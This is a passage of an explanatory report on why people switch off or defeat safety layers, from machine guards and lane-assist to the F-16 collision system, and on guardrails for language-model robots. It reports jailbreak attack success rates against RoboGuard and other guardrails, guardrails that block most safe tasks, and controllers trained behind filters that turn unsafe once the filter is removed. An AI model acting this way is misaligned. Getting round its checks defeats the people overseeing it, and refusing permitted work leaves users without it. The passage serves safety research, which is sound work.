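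The 37% and 27% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the share of safeguards defeated in metalworking and the second is the share of machines with a defeated safeguard across many industries. One machine can have several safeguards. If every machine had three and workers defeated 37% of them at random, 75% of machines would have at least one defeated safeguard (1 − 0.63³). In the second survey, the figure for wood and metal companies was 39.6% of machines, which is lower than this hypothetical 75%, so there may have been a real decline. Of the respondents, 57.3% believed that defeating had become rarer over ten years, and 18.5% thought it had become more common.

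Both surveys rely on estimates by safety staff rather than counts of machines. DGUV recruited its respondents at trade fairs and seminars and through journals and social media, so they were not a random sample. Their estimates also varied widely.

Managers often know. About half of the respondents (50.7%) said that a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard, which the survey treats as tolerance. Those companies had worse figures:

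| | Superiors tolerate defeating | Superiors do not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a defeated safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanently defeated safeguard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Companies with an accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV concludes that managers have a huge influence on whether people defeat safety systems. That is plausible, but managers are also more likely to know of at least one case in a company where defeating is common, so part of the difference may be due to frequent defeating making managers aware of it.

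Manufacturers' staff also set an example by defeating safeguards. About one in five respondents (21.3%) had seen them do this while installing or servicing a machine, and several said that the manufacturer's fitters had explained how to do it.

### Predicting defeat from its benefits

Respondents most often named fault clearance (63.3%) as a task for which workers defeat safeguards, followed by set-up and adjustment (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). In these tasks a worker usually has to watch the machine move from close by, which a guard prevents. The 2006 experts also named troubleshooting and setting up far more often than automatic operation.

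How often workers defeat a safeguard also depends on its type. In the second survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for devices such as light barriers. DGUV says the last figure is low because people find such devices less of a hindrance.

The insurers turned this reasoning into an assessment matrix, which DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) lists among its guidance. The assessor lists every task people do on the machine and compares how easy each one is with and without the safeguard. The more people benefit from defeating the safeguard, the more likely they are to do it.

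Take an invented packing machine behind a gate. Opening the gate stops the machine, and restarting it takes four minutes.

| Task | With the gate in use | With the gate defeated | Benefit of defeat | Predicted likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal packing | Nobody needs to open the gate | No difference | None | Low |
| Clearing a jam, six times a shift | 5 minutes each time | 1 minute each time | 24 minutes a shift | Significant |
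| Aligning the belt while it moves | Impossible | Possible | The worker can do the job | High |

Designers can also use the matrix to find changes that give workers less reason to defeat the gate, even if the gate is no harder to defeat. If a redesign cuts the restart to 30 seconds, defeating the gate saves only three minutes a shift. If the belt has a slow mode, in which it creeps forward while the worker holds down a switch, the worker can align it without defeating anything.

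Safety staff at four companies tried out a related method in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards*. ISO 14119 is the international standard for interlocks on guards. The staff chose from 72 possible incentives to bypass a safeguard, marked the effect of each as slight or significant, and rated the overall incentive from low to high. At one company, the gate on a small bag press rated "high" for troubleshooting and "moderate" for normal operation. The incentive therefore depends on both the task and the safeguard, and an average for the whole machine would hide this difference.

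The list of incentives includes false alarms from unreliable safeguards, but the staff did not select that incentive for any of the more than 40 combinations they assessed. They mostly recorded that the safeguard blocked the view, slowed the work or made a necessary task impossible, which were problems even when the safeguard worked correctly. The ratings are predictions, and the companies only judged whether they seemed accurate, which is a weaker test than counting how often workers defeated each safeguard.

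### The arithmetic of false alarms

Safety layers around learned controllers can obstruct legitimate work in the same way, and they also misjudge which actions are dangerous. Even a small error rate can produce many nuisance interventions, because most actions are harmless.

Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a safety layer catches every dangerous action but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are dangerous and 999,900 are harmless. The layer blocks all 100 dangerous actions and 9,999 harmless ones, which is about 100 nuisance interventions for each real one. In general,

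nuisance interventions per real one = f(1 − p) / (c × p)

where p is the share of actions that are dangerous, f the share of harmless actions that the layer blocks, and c the share of dangerous actions that it catches.

For someone whose software agent takes 200 actions a day, this means two needless blocks a day and one useful block every 50 days. By the time the layer first prevents harm, the user has probably seen about 100 needless blocks, each a reason to switch it off. The designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% to get one needless block for every useful one.

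A permission prompt before every action is the extreme case, with 9,999 needless prompts for each dangerous action. At that rate even a perfectly careful user would approve almost everything, so it is unsurprising that Claude Code's users rarely reject a prompt. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Code's classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions and caught 83% of dangerous ones. At the same assumed danger rate, that is about 48 needless blocks for each dangerous action it blocked.

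The ratio depends heavily on p, which is rarely known. If 1 action in 100 were dangerous, the layer with the 1% error rate would cause only one nuisance intervention per real one. Designers can therefore also reduce nuisance interventions by checking only the actions or situations where danger is relatively common.

### Which driver-assistance features stay on

Cars allow a direct test of whether people keep less annoying systems on, because observers can look up the settings. Lane departure warning alerts a driver who drifts out of the lane without signalling, and lane departure prevention also steers or brakes the car back into the lane. Both features check a human driver, so they are not safety layers around a learned controller.

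Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked which safety features were switched on in cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. They included only features that keep their last setting when the car restarts. In the first large study, described in *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), 51% of 983 cars had their lane system on, compared with at least 90% for other crash-avoidance features. Lane alerts can sound often in normal driving when there is no danger, whereas forward-collision warnings are rarer.

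Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, repeated the exercise in 2023 and found lane systems on in 87% of cars:

| Feature | Cars observed | Share switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Lane systems, 2016 | 983 | 51% |
| Lane systems, 2023 | 2,384 | 87% |
| Automatic emergency braking, 2023 | 293 | 93% |
| Speed warning, at least visual, 2023 | 1,214 | 70% |
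| Audible speed warning, 2023 | 763 | 14% |

In the first study, drivers kept on 54% of lane warnings that vibrated the seat or steering wheel and 46% of those that made a sound. By 2023, most of the makers studied had moved to vibration or offered it as a choice. Hyundai and Kia, the only two that still relied mainly on sounds, had the lowest share of lane systems switched on.

Automakers had also made the systems harder to turn off. Systems that drivers had to deactivate through a menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button. In 2016 the Volvo XC90 was the only model with such a menu, and 86% of them had the system on. In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Cox describes the new designs as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Because the systems became less annoying and harder to turn off together, the rise from 51%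 to 87% doesn't show how much either change would achieve alone.

Some of the rise also reflects which cars the researchers observed. Mazda and Volvo each made up about a third of the 2023 sample, and their owners rarely switch lane systems off. But use also rose among Ford, Honda and Volvo cars with lane departure prevention, so the mix of makers does not explain the whole rise. The study found that systems able to steer the car back into its lane were 54% more likely to be on than systems that only warned, but this comparison is weak because only 22 cars had a warning-only system.

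The gap between visual and audible speed warnings is larger, but it reflects more than annoyance. Only 2% of Mazdas had the audible warning on, but a Mazda owner's manual says the car leaves the factory with the warnings off, so many of these owners may never have heard it. Acceptance also depends on how far over the limit the alert sounds. In an earlier survey that Cox and colleagues cite, 80% of drivers said they would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, compared with 30% at 1–2 mph over.

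Automatic emergency braking is much more forceful than a beep, but it acts only when a crash is imminent, and 93% of drivers who could turn it off had left it on. This suggests that people mind frequent, needless interventions more than strong ones. However, most makers no longer let drivers turn the braking off, so the 293 cars behind this figure were an unusual group.

### How the F-16 system avoids annoying its pilots

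Air Force pilots sometimes fly working fighter jets into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Engineers added six warning systems to the F-16 to prevent this, but the systems often warned too early, and pilots ignored them or switched them off. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the accident rate per flight hour did not change.

A ground-collision warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it can be a nuisance to a competent pilot who is still in full control of a deliberate low pass. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, explain that an automatic system can wait until the pilot can no longer avoid the crash, then recover the aircraft and hand back control. Because it takes control instead of relying on the pilot to react, it can interfere less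 often than a warning system.

The engineers ranked three requirements, and a higher one always overrides a lower one:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not stop pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Collision avoidance is the system's whole purpose, but it is the lowest-priority requirement. The system becomes inactive if preventing a collision might endanger the aircraft or obstruct the mission. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an open-source version for other aircraft, explains that the system must not obstruct the mission because pilots turn off a system that constantly interferes, and it then provides no benefit.

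The developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort, to find out what they would regard as interference. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call the result a "nuisance budget". This budget is the time between the moment when pilots would no longer consider a recovery too early and the last moment when the most forceful recovery would still clear the ground.

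The cart from the first section shows how small this budget can be. At 3 m/s it needs 2.25 m to stop. Suppose a human driver would always start braking at least 3 m from the wall. A layer that steps in between 3 m and 2.25 m annoys nobody and still prevents the crash, but the cart crosses that stretch in a quarter of a second. The cart's layer decides only every half-second, so it could check at 3.5 m, where braking would seem premature, and next at 2 m, where it is too late. To be safe it would have to intervene early, so a layer that never annoys anyone has to be fast and accurate.

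Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that their trust depended mainly on the absence of false alarms. The pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it matched their training. Two arrows on the display move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point where the system intervenes, so the intervention does not surprise the pilot. The researchers warn that pilots could use the same arrows to fly closer to the ground than before.

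The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. FAA VAIL Project adds that in more than eight years after installation, no F-16 had crashed in the way the system is meant to prevent. The F-35 received it in 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week.

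This is the strongest case for unobtrusive design, although it involves only one system with highly trained users. Pilots can switch the system off, and none of these accounts gives the share of flights on which they do. The 15 interviewees were test pilots at the base, and their opinions may differ from those of pilots in ordinary squadrons.

### Guardrails that correct instead of refusing

A guardrail that refuses an action leaves the user with an unfinished task, and sometimes with a worse problem. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car heading for an obstacle at high speed, where refusing to steer causes the crash. Like a safety filter, the paper's guardrail replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, but it works from text descriptions of the situation.

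The researchers first define a margin ℓ, which measures the distance from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The guardrail then scores a proposed action a in situation z:

Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)]}

s′ is the state right after the action, z′ is the agent's new picture of the situation, and V(z′) is the smallest margin the system would reach later if the guardrail chose the best actions from then on. E is the expected value. If Q is positive, the action goes ahead; otherwise the guardrail replaces it with the highest-scoring action. The system learns these scores by trial and error in a simulator, and the same guardrail can then protect different agents.

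In one shopping test, the agent had a $50 budget, $469.89 of goods in the cart, and time to remove only five items. An unprotected language model removed cheaper items first and still had $118.98 of goods in the cart at checkout. The guardrail removed five items that brought the total down to $40.94. Across eight starting carts, the guardrail succeeded in seven, compared with four or five for the small unprotected models. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also succeeded in seven without the guardrail's training.

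In simulated driving, the researchers put the correcting guardrail around three language models and compared it with one that could only stop. The stopping guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the car could crash. Its success rate, the share of drives that reached the goal safely, was no higher than without a guardrail. The correcting guardrail had the highest success rate with all three models.

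In another test the guardrail gave advice to a simulated human driver, played by a language model. The results depended on how willing that driver was to listen:

| Simulated driver | Success without guardrail | Success with guardrail | Failure without guardrail | Failure with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

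The guardrail intervened in 62% of time steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the reluctant one. Both drove badly, so this may have been justified, but a real person might not tolerate so much advice. Pandya and colleagues showed that correction preserves more of the task than refusal does. They tested no human users, so we can only guess whether people would therefore leave the guardrail on.

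### When an unobtrusive layer misses the danger

A safety layer that rarely annoys people may also rarely act. The correcting guardrail let through nearly all safe actions, but it recognised only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery would fail, because it overestimated its ability to rescue the car later. Uber's braking delay had the same weakness.

Drivers accept visual speed warnings much more readily than audible ones, but Cox and colleagues note that visual warnings are easy to miss. They suggest starting with a visual alert and adding a sound only if the driver does not slow down. Drivers who miss the visual alert would still be warned, and those who respond to it would not have to hear the sound.

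The F-16's ranking also has a drawback. If the system cannot confirm the aircraft's orientation, it does nothing, since a wrong correction could fly the aircraft into the ground. That makes sense with a trained pilot on board who is usually able to fly. It would be a poor rule for an unsupervised learned controller, because the safety layer would not act when the sensors were unreliable.

A quieter design protects people better only if the added use more than makes up for the dangers it misses. If a redesign raised the share of drivers who keep a lane system on from 51% to 87%, the system could catch 41% fewer of the dangerous drifts that occur while it is on and still prevent as many overall (0.51 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.59). If it caught fewer than that, the more annoying version would be safer, even though more drivers switched it off. This assumes that drivers who switch the system off are no more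 likely to drift than the others.

Less intrusive design also does little to stop people who want to do exactly what the layer prevents. A driver who puts a figurine in front of the camera so they can eat lunch is avoiding a correct warning, and would still have a reason to do so if there were fewer false alarms. In the insurers' second survey, 53.5% of safety staff favoured safeguards that give people less reason or opportunity to defeat them, 66.9% wanted a clear commitment from management, and 72.4% wanted "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can tell a person from a machine and controls that detect when someone has defeated a safeguard.

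## How well do guardrails on language-model robots hold under deliberate attack?

Someone who gives a robot orders in ordinary language can try to get past its guardrails by rewording them, whereas a driver needs a device such as a figurine to fool a camera. This makes language-model robots a demanding test for guardrails, and several research groups have measured how well the guardrails hold.

### How a language model comes to control a robot

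*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. In the first, the model is a planner, and engineers give it a list of the robot's existing skills, such as moving to a place or grabbing an object. The model turns an instruction like "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen" into a sequence of those skills, which other software carries out. In the second, a single model converts camera images and instructions directly into movements, so there may be no written plan to inspect.

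Many robot planners are chatbot models trained to refuse harmful requests. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb no matter who asks, but whether a robot's action is harmful depends on the scene. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug but dangerous over someone's hand. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* notes that the movement can be identical in both cases. Researchers have talked language-model robots into hazardous acts despite their models' refusal training.

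### How RoboGuard works

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a guardrail that checks a planner's proposals against the scene. Before the robot starts work, its designer gives RoboGuard some general rules and a description of the robot's skills. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot works, its mapping software supplies a map of how places connect and which objects the robot can reach from each place.

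A second language model reads the rules, the skills and the map. It never receives the user's messages, so the user cannot argue with it. It reasons through each rule in writing and turns it into a constraint in linear temporal logic, a form of the temporal logic in which designers write a shield's rule. The basic statements are actions in named places, such as goto(workshop). The symbol ¬ means "not", G means "at every step" and F means "at some step". RoboGuard then joins the constraints with ∧, which means "and", so that a plan has to satisfy all of them:

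φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

Suppose a robot is in a corridor with doors to a workshop and a storeroom, and the map shows a chemical spill in the workshop. The user asks for a box from the storeroom. From the rule about hazardous areas, the second model derives the constraint

G ¬goto(workshop)

The planner proposes goto(workshop), then goto(storeroom), so that the robot can collect a trolley on the way. RoboGuard turns the constraint into a small state machine that starts in the state "no violation" and moves permanently to "violation" if it reads goto(workshop). RoboGuard feeds the plan to the machine one action at a time and accepts it only if the machine is still in "no violation" at the end. This plan fails at the first action, but going straight to the storeroom would pass.

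According to the paper, this stage follows the user's request as closely as the constraints allow. The published algorithm is simpler. It either accepts the whole plan or returns the safety constraints in its place, after which the planner can try again. It does not remove the visit to the workshop and keep the rest of the plan.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposes. A shield gives a similar guarantee, but here a language model writes a new formal rule for each scene. The proof covers how RoboGuard enforces the constraints but cannot establish that they are the right ones. If the second model overlooked the spill, RoboGuard could let the robot drive through it.

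### The original experiments

The researchers used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both as the planner and as RoboGuard's second model. They tried to make the robot carry out seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. Ten wordings of each, tested at three types of simulated site, gave 210 trials per attack.

The attacks ranged from plain requests to prompts that an automated attacker had refined over many attempts. In the hardest tests, the attacker tested its prompts on the guarded robot itself and had access to the robot's map, RoboGuard's constraints, or both.

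| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard adversarial wording | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated, prepared on the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated, prepared on the guarded robot | – | 2.5% |
| Same, and the attacker sees the map | – | 2.9% |
| Same, and the attacker sees the constraints | – | 3.8% |
| Same, and the attacker sees both | – | 5.2% |

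The middle column shows how the planner's trained refusals performed alone. They stopped almost 99% of plain requests but fewer than 8% of the automated attacks. RoboGuard stopped about 97.5% of the automated attacks that got past the refusals. The robot completed all of its safe tasks, such as finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, with and without RoboGuard.

An attacker who could see the map and the constraints succeeded about once in 19 attempts, more than twice as often as one who had prepared on the unguarded robot. The paper calls this increase marginal, and it is small compared with 92%. But all of these attackers only reworded requests, and none altered the map or the robot's software.

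The team repeated part of the experiment on a real Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. All 35 automated attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none with it, and the robot still completed all ten safe tasks with RoboGuard running. In one trial, the planner received an order to collide with a person who was not yet on the map. RoboGuard let the robot explore, then wrote a constraint against approaching the person once the map included them. The samples are small, so zero failures in 35 attacks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, and zero needless blocks in ten tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

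RoboGuard's failures came from constraints that the second model missed or got wrong. In some trials, the model had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped the model from reasoning in writing, the share of attacks that succeeded in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. When they also made its output more random, the share reached 25.7%.

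Each check took one query to the second model and about 4,300 tokens, the small units of text that language models process. An automated attack took 15 queries and 20,000 to 53,000 tokens. Ravichandran and colleagues regard this difference as an extra burden on attackers. However, an attacker has to find a working prompt only once, while the robot's operator has to run a check every time the planner proposes a plan.

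### An independent test of six guardrails

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested RoboGuard and five other guardrails on the same simulated household robot. They gave the robot 300 unsafe instructions, covering dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, under five kinds of attack. They also gave it 300 safe instructions. They ran the tests with two planners, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, and recorded how often the harm happened in the simulator.

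| Guardrail | What it does | Harm, GPT-4o | Harm, DeepSeek | Safe requests blocked, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | 41.9% | – |
| AgentSpec | Checks each action against fixed rules | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| RoboGuard | Checks the plan against constraints for the scene | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Classifies the text of the request | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
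| EMBGuard | Classifies the text of the request | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| MADRA | Has several language models debate the request | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboSafe | Checks each action against rules a language model writes | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

RoboGuard roughly halved the harm, a much weaker result than in the original experiments. However, those experiments counted unsafe plans, while the later study counted harm that the robot completed. The tasks also differed. The original robot mostly drove around offices and outdoor sites, while a household robot also handles objects and appliances, which gives it more ways to cause harm.

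Wang and colleagues also report that RoboGuard never intervened in 82% of the attacked episodes with GPT-4o. This is hard to reconcile with the drop in the harm rate from 48% to 24%, because intervening in the other 18% of episodes could have lowered the rate only to about 30%. The benchmark may count an episode as having no intervention if RoboGuard rejected one plan and then accepted a safer one. The harm rate is therefore a better measure of RoboGuard's protection than the 82% figure.

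RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions when GPT-4o was the planner. The robot completed 11% of its safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail, which would give an operator an obvious reason to switch RoboSafe off. Ray's limits on gates make some trade-off between preventing harm and allowing safe tasks unavoidable when the evidence is imperfect, but they don't necessarily require one this severe.

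RoboGuard blocked few safe requests, but it made safe tasks slower. With GPT-4o, its own processing added about 7.6 seconds per safe task, and those tasks took 2.8 times as long as without a guardrail. With DeepSeek, they took 15 times as long.

Giving the two classifiers the robot's camera image as well as the request weakened protection, although the researchers expected it to improve decisions. With GPT-4o as the planner, the share of attacks missed rose from 40% to 54% for Llama Guard and from 33% to 64% for EMBGuard. EMBGuard's result is surprising because *EMBGuard* (2026) describes training the classifier to recognize physical hazards using 15,100 pairs of images and actions. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household objects in the image made dangerous requests look harmless. The image also led the classifiers to block fewer safe requests. Scene information therefore improves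 a guardrail only if the guardrail can identify which part of the scene makes the action dangerous.

### Hazards that the rules leave out

A command can be dangerous even if nobody intends harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) compares RoboGuard with the paper's own guardrail, SafeGate, on 230 commands written for the comparison. Both guardrails used GPT-4o. RoboGuard allowed 39% of the unsafe commands and blocked 25% of the safe ones.

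In a further test with 30 hazardous simulated tasks, RoboGuard allowed 28. It missed every task where the danger came from missing information or from the state the robot would leave the room in. One command in the study was to bring a bottle from the fridge to a person in the bedroom, without specifying what the bottle contained. Carrying a bottle breaks no obvious rule, and RoboGuard cannot request clarification because it can only accept or reject a plan.

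The SafeGate guardrail uses a language model to look for hazards in the command, the surroundings and what is known about the person the robot serves. A fixed procedure then authorises the command, rejects it or asks the user for more information. In testing, SafeGate authorised 93% of the safe commands and none of the unsafe ones. However, it asked for clarification on only 28% of the commands that the test classed as ambiguous, and the same team designed both the guardrail and the test.

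When asked directly whether each command was safe, GPT-4o authorised none of the unsafe commands but held back 48% of the safe ones. It therefore caught hazards that RoboGuard, which uses the same model, had missed. This suggests that RoboGuard's weakness came partly from its short list of rules and its two possible answers, although a model that stops about half of all safe commands will also stop many dangerous ones through caution alone.

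*HomeGuard* (2026) argues that rule-based guardrails struggle in cluttered homes because objects can interact in too many ways for anyone to write a rule for each. It proposes instead a guardrail built on a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. *GuardianBench* (2026) tests whether such models detect when the scene makes an ordinary instruction unsafe.

### Working without a prepared map

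RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, and its designers acknowledge that a badly corrupted one would cause safety failures. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a guardrail from some of the same researchers that works without a map or safety rules for the particular place. CORE builds its own constraints from camera images.

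A vision-language model first names the areas that the robot should use or avoid, such as the surroundings of a wet-floor sign. Another program outlines these areas in the image, and a depth camera places them on a grid of the floor. The barrier function h is the robot's distance from the edge of the safe area. A safety filter like the cart's then corrects the robot's commands, but the boundary it enforces depends on how the vision-language model interpreted the scene.

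In simulation, CORE prevented the violation in 93% of 30 runs with a goal that would lead the robot into danger, and allowed 97% of 30 safe runs. A version that had to write its rules before seeing the site prevented only 17% of violations, and a filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none. On a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot, CORE handled 26 of 30 runs correctly. Most of its failures there came from overlooking an object or marking the danger in the wrong place.

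CORE's model takes about four seconds to analyse an image, so a robot moving at 1 m/s travels about 4 m and can enter a dangerous area before CORE identifies it. The paper derives a guarantee that at least 90% of journeys stay safe if the model detects hazards as reliably as the researchers assumed from their test images. The experiments used dangerous goals instead of reworded requests, and nobody tried to deceive the camera, so they don't show how well CORE would hold against someone who did.

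### The argument for several layers

In *Beyond alignment* (Science Robotics, April 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue that robots need layered guardrails that take context into account. According to Penn Engineering, they recommend three lines of defence: explicit rules in the model's standing instructions, checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that teaches the model when actions are safe. If one fails, another may still prevent harm. Several of these researchers also built RoboGuard, so the article is not independent support for it.

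Kim and colleagues propose a more detailed architecture for the checks, in which a "decision gate" screens plans and an "action gate" limits the robot's movements as it carries them out. The action gate cannot detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and the decision gate may be too slow to prevent a collision.

The paper gives the example of a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. If the decision gate forbade hot objects near children, the robot would freeze with the pan in its hand. In the proposed design, the decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep it far enough from the child. The action gate might require 1 m of clearance because the pan is hot, rather than the 0.3 m needed to avoid a collision, and it would slow the robot down.

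Kim and colleagues require every plan and command to pass through the guardrail, which is Anderson's condition of complete mediation. Neither this requirement nor RoboGuard's proof offers any protection if someone with access to the software has removed the guardrail.

The proposal also requires the guardrail to be independent of the model it checks, with separate parameters and training. RoboGuard only partly met this condition. Its second model did not see the user's messages, but it was GPT-4o, the same model as the planner. As with Claude Code's classifier and the human testers, a second check adds little if it misses the same dangers as the first. Kim and colleagues admit that even models from different companies may share training data and so make the same mistakes. Their article is a position paper and does not test the complete architecture.

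### The case for training safety into the controller

Kim and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that safe behaviour should come from the model itself. Its supporters want makers to train for safety from the start, so that the model takes it into account when making decisions. The RoboGuard experiments give this view some support, because trained refusals stopped almost all plain harmful requests, leaving little for the guardrail to block except deliberate attacks.

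Outside checks also depend on training. RoboGuard's second model has to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon, and CORE's has to recognise what a line of traffic cones means. If makers don't train models to recognise such hazards, guardrails built on them will miss the hazards too. Training may matter even more for models that turn images directly into movements, because they produce no written plan for a guardrail like RoboGuard to check. A filter on the movements could still prevent collisions, but it would miss most hazards that depend on meaning.

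Automated attacks on the unguarded planner succeeded 92% of the time, which is the main argument against relying on training alone. Kim and colleagues add that training data rarely contains catastrophic failures, so a model has few examples of the situations that matter most. With training alone, nothing outside the model stops the robot from acting on a dangerous decision.

Kim and colleagues suggest that planners could be trained to stop proposing actions that the external safety gates would reject. The robot would then lose less time to blocked plans, and its operator would have less reason to remove the gates.

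## What does a learned controller do once its safety layer is gone?

A planner that has learned to anticipate its safety gates may stay within their limits even after someone removes the gates. But some ways of training a controller behind a safety layer can leave it dangerous without that layer.

Many robot controllers are trained with reinforcement learning. The controller tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its policy to collect more reward. Early attempts can be dangerous, so engineers sometimes run a shield or filter during training. The controller can then make mistakes without crashing, but it never encounters the consequences those mistakes would have had.

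Suppose the cart from the first section learned with its filter in place and now always outputs a command of +2 m/s². When the cart is 4 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, the filter still stops it in time. If someone removes the filter, the same commands accelerate the cart until it hits the wall one second later at √(3² + 2 × 2 × 4) = 5 m/s.

### Why the learner may not notice the danger

At the first decision, the filter reduces every request above 0.28 m/s² to 0.28. Requests for 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s² all produce the same movement and earn the same reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer the smallest. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. On open floor, where the filter allows +2 m/s², accelerating probably earns more than coasting, so the learner may settle on requesting +2 everywhere.

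Aliasing can also stop learning altogether. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that if the filter gives most requests the same result early in training, the learner may learn that its choice makes no difference and stop improving.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction. If u is the proposed command, Φ(u) the command that the filter sends on, and R the reward for the resulting movement, the learner receives

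R(Φ(u)) − λ|u − Φ(u)|

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, a first request for +2 costs the cart 1.72 points, a request for +1 costs 0.72, and a request for 0.28 costs nothing. At the next decision the filter insists on −2 m/s², so another request for +2 costs 4 points. The controller can avoid these losses by braking early.

Without the filter, a controller that has learned this perfectly stops before the wall, but a small error can still cause a crash. If the controller commands 0.5 m/s² instead of 0.28 and then brakes fully, the cart hits the wall at 0.9 m/s. That is much better than hitting it at 5 m/s, but the filter would have prevented the crash.

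### Four ways to train behind a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues set out the main options in 2017. Later work added the option of recording only the action the machine carried out. The table shows each option applied to the cart's first request.

| Training method | What the learner records | What it learns about asking for +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer only safe actions | It could not ask for more than 0.28 | Nothing |
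| Replace unsafe actions and reward the proposal | +2 earned the reward for 0.28 | +2 is as good as 0.28 |
| Replace unsafe actions and penalise the proposal | +2 earned that reward minus a penalty | +2 is worse than 0.28 |
| Replace unsafe actions and credit the executed action | 0.28 earned the reward | Nothing directly |

A learner that could choose only from safe actions has no experience of unsafe ones. If someone removes the shield, its preferences among the newly available actions may be little more than guesses.

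Alshiekh and colleagues expect unsafe proposals to become part of the best policy if those proposals receive the reward, because the shield makes them harmless. Penalizing unsafe proposals discourages them but does not guarantee that they disappear. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the shield to stay on after training in both cases, and they did not test what happens without it.

When training credits the executed action, the controller learns from the filter's corrections. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), this suits algorithms that can learn from actions other than their own. Other algorithms have to record the action the controller proposed. If the learner estimates the value of actions only from those the filter let through, it has to extrapolate to unsafe ones and may overestimate their value.

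### Experiments with the layer on and off

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 simulated controllers for the largest comparison, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They ran each training method ten times with different random seeds and tested every finished controller 100 times with the layer on and off. One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In the others, a spacecraft had to approach another slowly enough to dock, in two or three dimensions, while a runtime assurance layer enforced speed limits.

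In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, then tested it in 1,000 random environments. The penalty applied to proposed commands that broke the filter's safety condition or differed from the filtered command. The table shows the share of successful runs, alongside Hamilton and colleagues' results for one common learning algorithm and one type of layer.

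| Task | Penalty in training | Success with layer | Success without layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Hamilton) | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum (Hamilton) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking (Hamilton) | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking (Hamilton) | Yes | 73% | 46% |
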